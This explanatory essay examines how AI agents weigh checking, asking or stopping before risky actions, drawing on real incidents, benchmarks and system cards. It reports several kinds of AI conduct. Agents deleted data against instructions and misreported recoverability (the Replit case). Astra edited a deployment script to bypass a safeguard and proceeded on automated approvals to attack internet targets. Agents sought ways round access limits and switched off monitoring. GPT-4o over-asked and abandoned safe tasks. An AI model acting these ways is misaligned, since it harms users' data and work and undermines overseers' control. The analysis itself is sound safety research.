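Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old build folder", and the agent finds two folders that could fit. Let $p$ be the chance that it picks the wrong one and $C$ the working time lost if it does. A check takes $k$ minutes and leaves a fraction $r$ of the original risk. The expected loss in minutes is then

$$k + r\,p\,C,$$

and the check is worthwhile when $(1-r)\,p\,C$ is greater than $k$.

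In the invented example below, looking inside the folder takes 2 minutes and removes 90% of the risk, while asking the user takes 10 minutes and removes 99%. The last three columns give the expected loss in minutes.

| Work lost if wrong | Chance of error | Delete at once | Look inside first | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 4 hours | 1% | 2.4 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
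| 4 hours | 20% | 48 | 6.8 | 10.5 |
| 160 hours | 1% | 96 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| 160 hours | 20% | 1,920 | 194 | 29 |

If the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong to delete a folder, it should delete the folder if rebuilding it takes five minutes, look inside first if rebuilding would take four hours, and ask first if the folder holds a month's work. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, make the same point by comparing a read-only search with an irreversible transfer. Both may have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the search is easy to repeat, so a safeguard based only on uncertainty would apply the wrong amount of scrutiny to both. RiskEval's answer threshold is based on similar reasoning about the consequences of an error.

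Often the best choice is to make the action reversible. If moving the folder to the trash takes one minute and restoring it takes five, a 20% chance of picking the wrong folder means an expected loss of two minutes, however valuable the contents are. The chance of error stays the same, but the user can undo the mistake as long as they notice it before someone empties the trash.

A check must also be able to reveal the error. Rereading an outdated listing doesn't reduce the risk, and neither does looking inside a folder whose contents don't show whether anyone still needs it.

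### Three agents that deleted data

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through a command line, to move his files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can rename the file instead, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it. Listing the destination before moving any files would have exposed the mistake.

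Later that year, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked its agent to clear a project's cache. According to the user, the agent ran the delete command on the root of the D: drive, with an option that suppresses the usual confirmation. This is close to the worst version of the folder example, because the agent had the wrong target and used a command that is hard to undo.

The third case is less clearly one of misperception. Also in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results. A model's account of its past behaviour is poor evidence of the cause, but if the results did look empty, a mistaken belief contributed to the deletion, as did the agent's failure to follow the instruction. Lemkin restored the data,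 although the agent had told him he could not.

Like the Tesla crashes in poor visibility, these cases show how such failures happen, but not how often.

### Reporting a wall and walking into it

An agent can have an accurate picture of its surroundings and still act badly. To separate this failure from misperception, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, placed gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, in a text-based maze on a 9 by 9 grid. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step it received the complete map, including its own position, then wrote out its reasoning and chose one of four directions.

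They estimated the model's beliefs with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read facts such as the agent's position from the model's internal activity. They also inferred how much the model valued each position by finding the values that best explained its moves. The belief-action gap compares the chosen action $a$ with the best action available under the estimated belief $q$:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a'))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\bigl[g(T(s,a))\bigr]$$

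Here $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $g$ is the inferred value of that state. Suppose the probes assign a 70% probability to the agent being in one square and 30% to its being in another. Suppose also that going up is worth 1 point in the first square and 0 in the second, while going left is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Going up has an expected value of 0.7 and going left has 0.3, so an agent that goes left has a gap of 0.4.

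Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs became less sharp as it reasoned, so the improvement did not seem to come from a more precise idea of where the agent was.

There are reasons to be cautious about those averages. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate value models for the two conditions, so the two gaps aren't on exactly the same scale. On unfamiliar states, the value models predicted only 29% of the language model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. The probes also located the agent less accurately after reasoning, which could mean the information had become harder to read rather than that the language model was less sure.

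In a second, more direct set of measurements, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction, which showed when its preference changed. The preference typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. They also asked the model factual questions about the maze at some of these points. It answered 82.8% correctly before its preference settled and 83.0% afterwards.

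The model changed its preferred direction 682 times, and only 14 of those changes coincided with a change in the correctness of any of its six answers about the current state. In 161 cases it switched from a good direction to a bad one, and in 66 of those all six answers were still right. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported a wall in its chosen direction and then walked into it.

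The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time its confidence in its eventual action was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that confidence was at least 95%. An agent that writes a mistaken conclusion into its own reasoning may therefore act on it even when it has better information elsewhere.

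Because the experiment gave the model full information and hitting a wall wasted only a move, it doesn't test whether an agent becomes more careful when its information is poor or a mistake would be serious. It does show that a model's knowledge can fail to guide its actions, which would make extra checks less useful.

### Raising the risk in a familiar task

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) varied the danger directly. They started with 157 records of agents in which ordinary use, without an attacker, had created a risk. They cut each record off where the risk first appeared and, where possible, again just before the agent acted on that risk. The model under test then wrote the next thought and action. Altered versions brought the total to 1,249 items, 947 cut at the first point and 302 at the second.

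One task is to shut down a computer at midnight. In the original version, a video editor is still running and the system warns of data loss. Shang and colleagues print the responses of one agent, which noticed the warning and chose to shut down anyway. When they replaced the video editor with a half-finished database migration, the agent waited. In this instance, at least, it kept a larger safety margin when the stakes were higher.

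Because an agent that refuses everything would look safe, they also wrote versions in which there was a safe way to do what the user asked, such as one where all work on the computer was already saved. A panel of three language models judged each response. The table gives the share of unsafe actions for six of the 20 models. The last column covers all items with no safe way to do the task, and gives the share in which the model's written reasoning treated the risk as a concern but the model still acted unsafely.

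| Model | Unsafe, safe way exists | Unsafe, no safe way | Unsafe despite noting the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 26.8% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 33.0% | 12.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 40.0% | 10.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 32B | 13.0% | 36.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.2% | 69.2% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 77.4% | 24.4% |

All the models did much worse when the right response was to stop, ask or suggest something else. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, nearly two fifths of the unsafe actions followed reasoning that treated the risk as a concern, so better perception would not have prevented them. In most of the others, the reasoning missed the risk or mentioned it as an unimportant detail.

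Shang and colleagues then changed one source of risk at a time. In one test, they removed oversight, meaning the chance for someone to review or stop an action before it takes effect. An agent should be more careful when nobody can catch its mistake, but of 86 cases in which a model had acted safely on the original task, 45 became unsafe. When the action instead affected more people or files, 14 of 78 previously safe cases became unsafe.

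Part of that reversal may have a less worrying explanation. In one of the tasks, a user wants to send a customer list to a marketing agency. In the version without oversight, the user approves sharing "standard marketing contact info" in advance and then becomes unavailable. All nine models that Shang and colleagues show for this task sent the list, and some may have treated the approval as permission. Some reversals would also occur by chance, since the count includes only cases that went well the first time. The numbers for each model are also small, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversing in 2 of 10 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7 of 13.

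The main results pool the two cut-off points, so they don't show whether agents hold back more just before acting than when the risk first appears. The safety judgments are also imperfect. On a sample of 84 actions, a larger panel of five models agreed with human reviewers 79% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish 27% from 77%, but not to rank models whose scores are only a few points apart.

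### Giving agents permission to quit

Stopping is the simplest safety margin an agent can keep, but many agents receive no instruction that allows it. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents are told they may stop. They used ToolEmu, in which one language model acts as the agent and another simulates its tools, such as a bank account or a smart lock. The 144 tasks have harmless aims but leave out important details, and the simulated tools respond in ways designed to provoke mistakes.

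Twelve models attempted the tasks under three prompts. The first was a standard agent prompt, and the second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The table shows results for five of the twelve models, with the standard prompt before each arrow and the third prompt after it.

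| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Share of tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all twelve models, the instruction to quit raised safety by an average of 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that only explicit instructions overcome.

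Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned 72% of its tasks yet remained almost as helpful. Its helpfulness was already low, at about 1 out of 3, and Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But every task in the set contained a hazard, so an agent that quit at random would also have avoided a lot of harm. There were no ordinary tasks to show how much useful work such an agent would leave undone. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt can widen an agent's safety margin, but much weaker evidence that the agent quits the right tasks.

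GPT-5 evidently found safer ways to do the work instead of relying on quitting. Under the standard prompt, it already scored higher for safety than nine of the other eleven models did when told to quit, and it was also the most helpful.

### Rates of damage in company tests

Developers now publish some rates themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or accounts, and complicated permissions, but there was a safe way to complete each one. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval.

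| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sol took destructive actions without the policy but none with it, and Astra took none in either condition. Seeing none in a test doesn't rule out a small risk. Simulated payments also went wrong far more often than deletions, so an agent that rarely takes destructive actions isn't necessarily careful with other irreversible ones.

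The blog post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra's advantage in realistic work is only two- to threefold, much smaller than in OpenAI's most dramatic tests. The table supports this under the confirmation policy, the default for users, where the overall rate fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. Without the policy, the improvement was more than fivefold.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, switching off monitoring or uploading sensitive files, in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600. Even at that low rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would get about six flags daily.

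*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* cites a figure of 0.3% of cases from Anthropic's section on its models' destructive actions in production. Comparing this figure with OpenAI's can't show which company's agents are safer, because the tasks and definitions differ.

### When the agent knows better

Some destructive behaviour has little to do with perception, so more accurate file listings would not help. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive while it is taking them.

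In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change, and a safeguard blocked deployment from the unreviewed version of the code. Astra perceived the barrier correctly but edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again. In a separate test that began just after the agent had met a warning or an access restriction, Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

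An agent that asks for permission may still act without getting it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra often asked the user before taking certain actions, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, it had noted in its reasoning that the replies were automated. Astra attacked targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the rules prohibited it more explicitly. The institute notes that Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on real systems could differ.

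The remedy depends on why the agent failed to hold back. An agent that mistakes one folder for another needs a check that would reveal the error, while one that deletes a folder it knows is off limits needs training to respect the limit, or an account without permission to delete the folder.

### Agents that ask too often

An agent that asks about everything keeps interrupting its user and saves them little work. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested for this problem with 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones in personnel management and computer operations. In the safe scenarios, the user had supplied the missing information or explicitly approved the action. The researchers then added a prompt telling the agent when to pause.

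| Model | Hazards blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% → 83% | 79% → 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% → 76% | 29% → 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% → 78% | 71% → 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 82% | 46% → 63% |

GPT-4o blocked many more hazards, but it completed only one of the 24 safe tasks, down from 19. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. An experiment with only hazardous tasks, like Bonagiri and colleagues', would have made the prompt look like a clear success. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on both measures, so the prompt doesn't always reduce completion of safe tasks.

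Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian got better results by moving the decision to pause outside the agent. Before each tool call, a program checked that the required details were present and that the system was in the expected state. A separate model then judged whether the user had authorised the action. Across seven models, these checks blocked 88% to 91% of hazards and allowed 75% to 92% of safe tasks. The scenarios contained exactly the three kinds of gap that the checks were designed to catch, so the checks would probably do less well on hazards their designers had not anticipated.

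Developers are also trying to make agents less hesitant to act. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, notes that Astra asks for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and may stop when the user expects it to continue. The guide offers prompts that tell the model to "bias towards action" and carry on without approval unless a step is "clearly destructive or irreversible". Another prompt tells the agent to prepare everything first, so that the user can approve the finished result in one step.

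This places the questions roughly where the folder example suggests, since a reversible mistake rarely justifies an interruption. But the agent has to recognise which steps are irreversible, and that judgement depends on the same perception that may be wrong. Moving files is normally easy to undo, but it destroyed Gupta's files because the destination folder did not exist. An agent that believed the folder existed would have seen nothing clearly destructive about the command.
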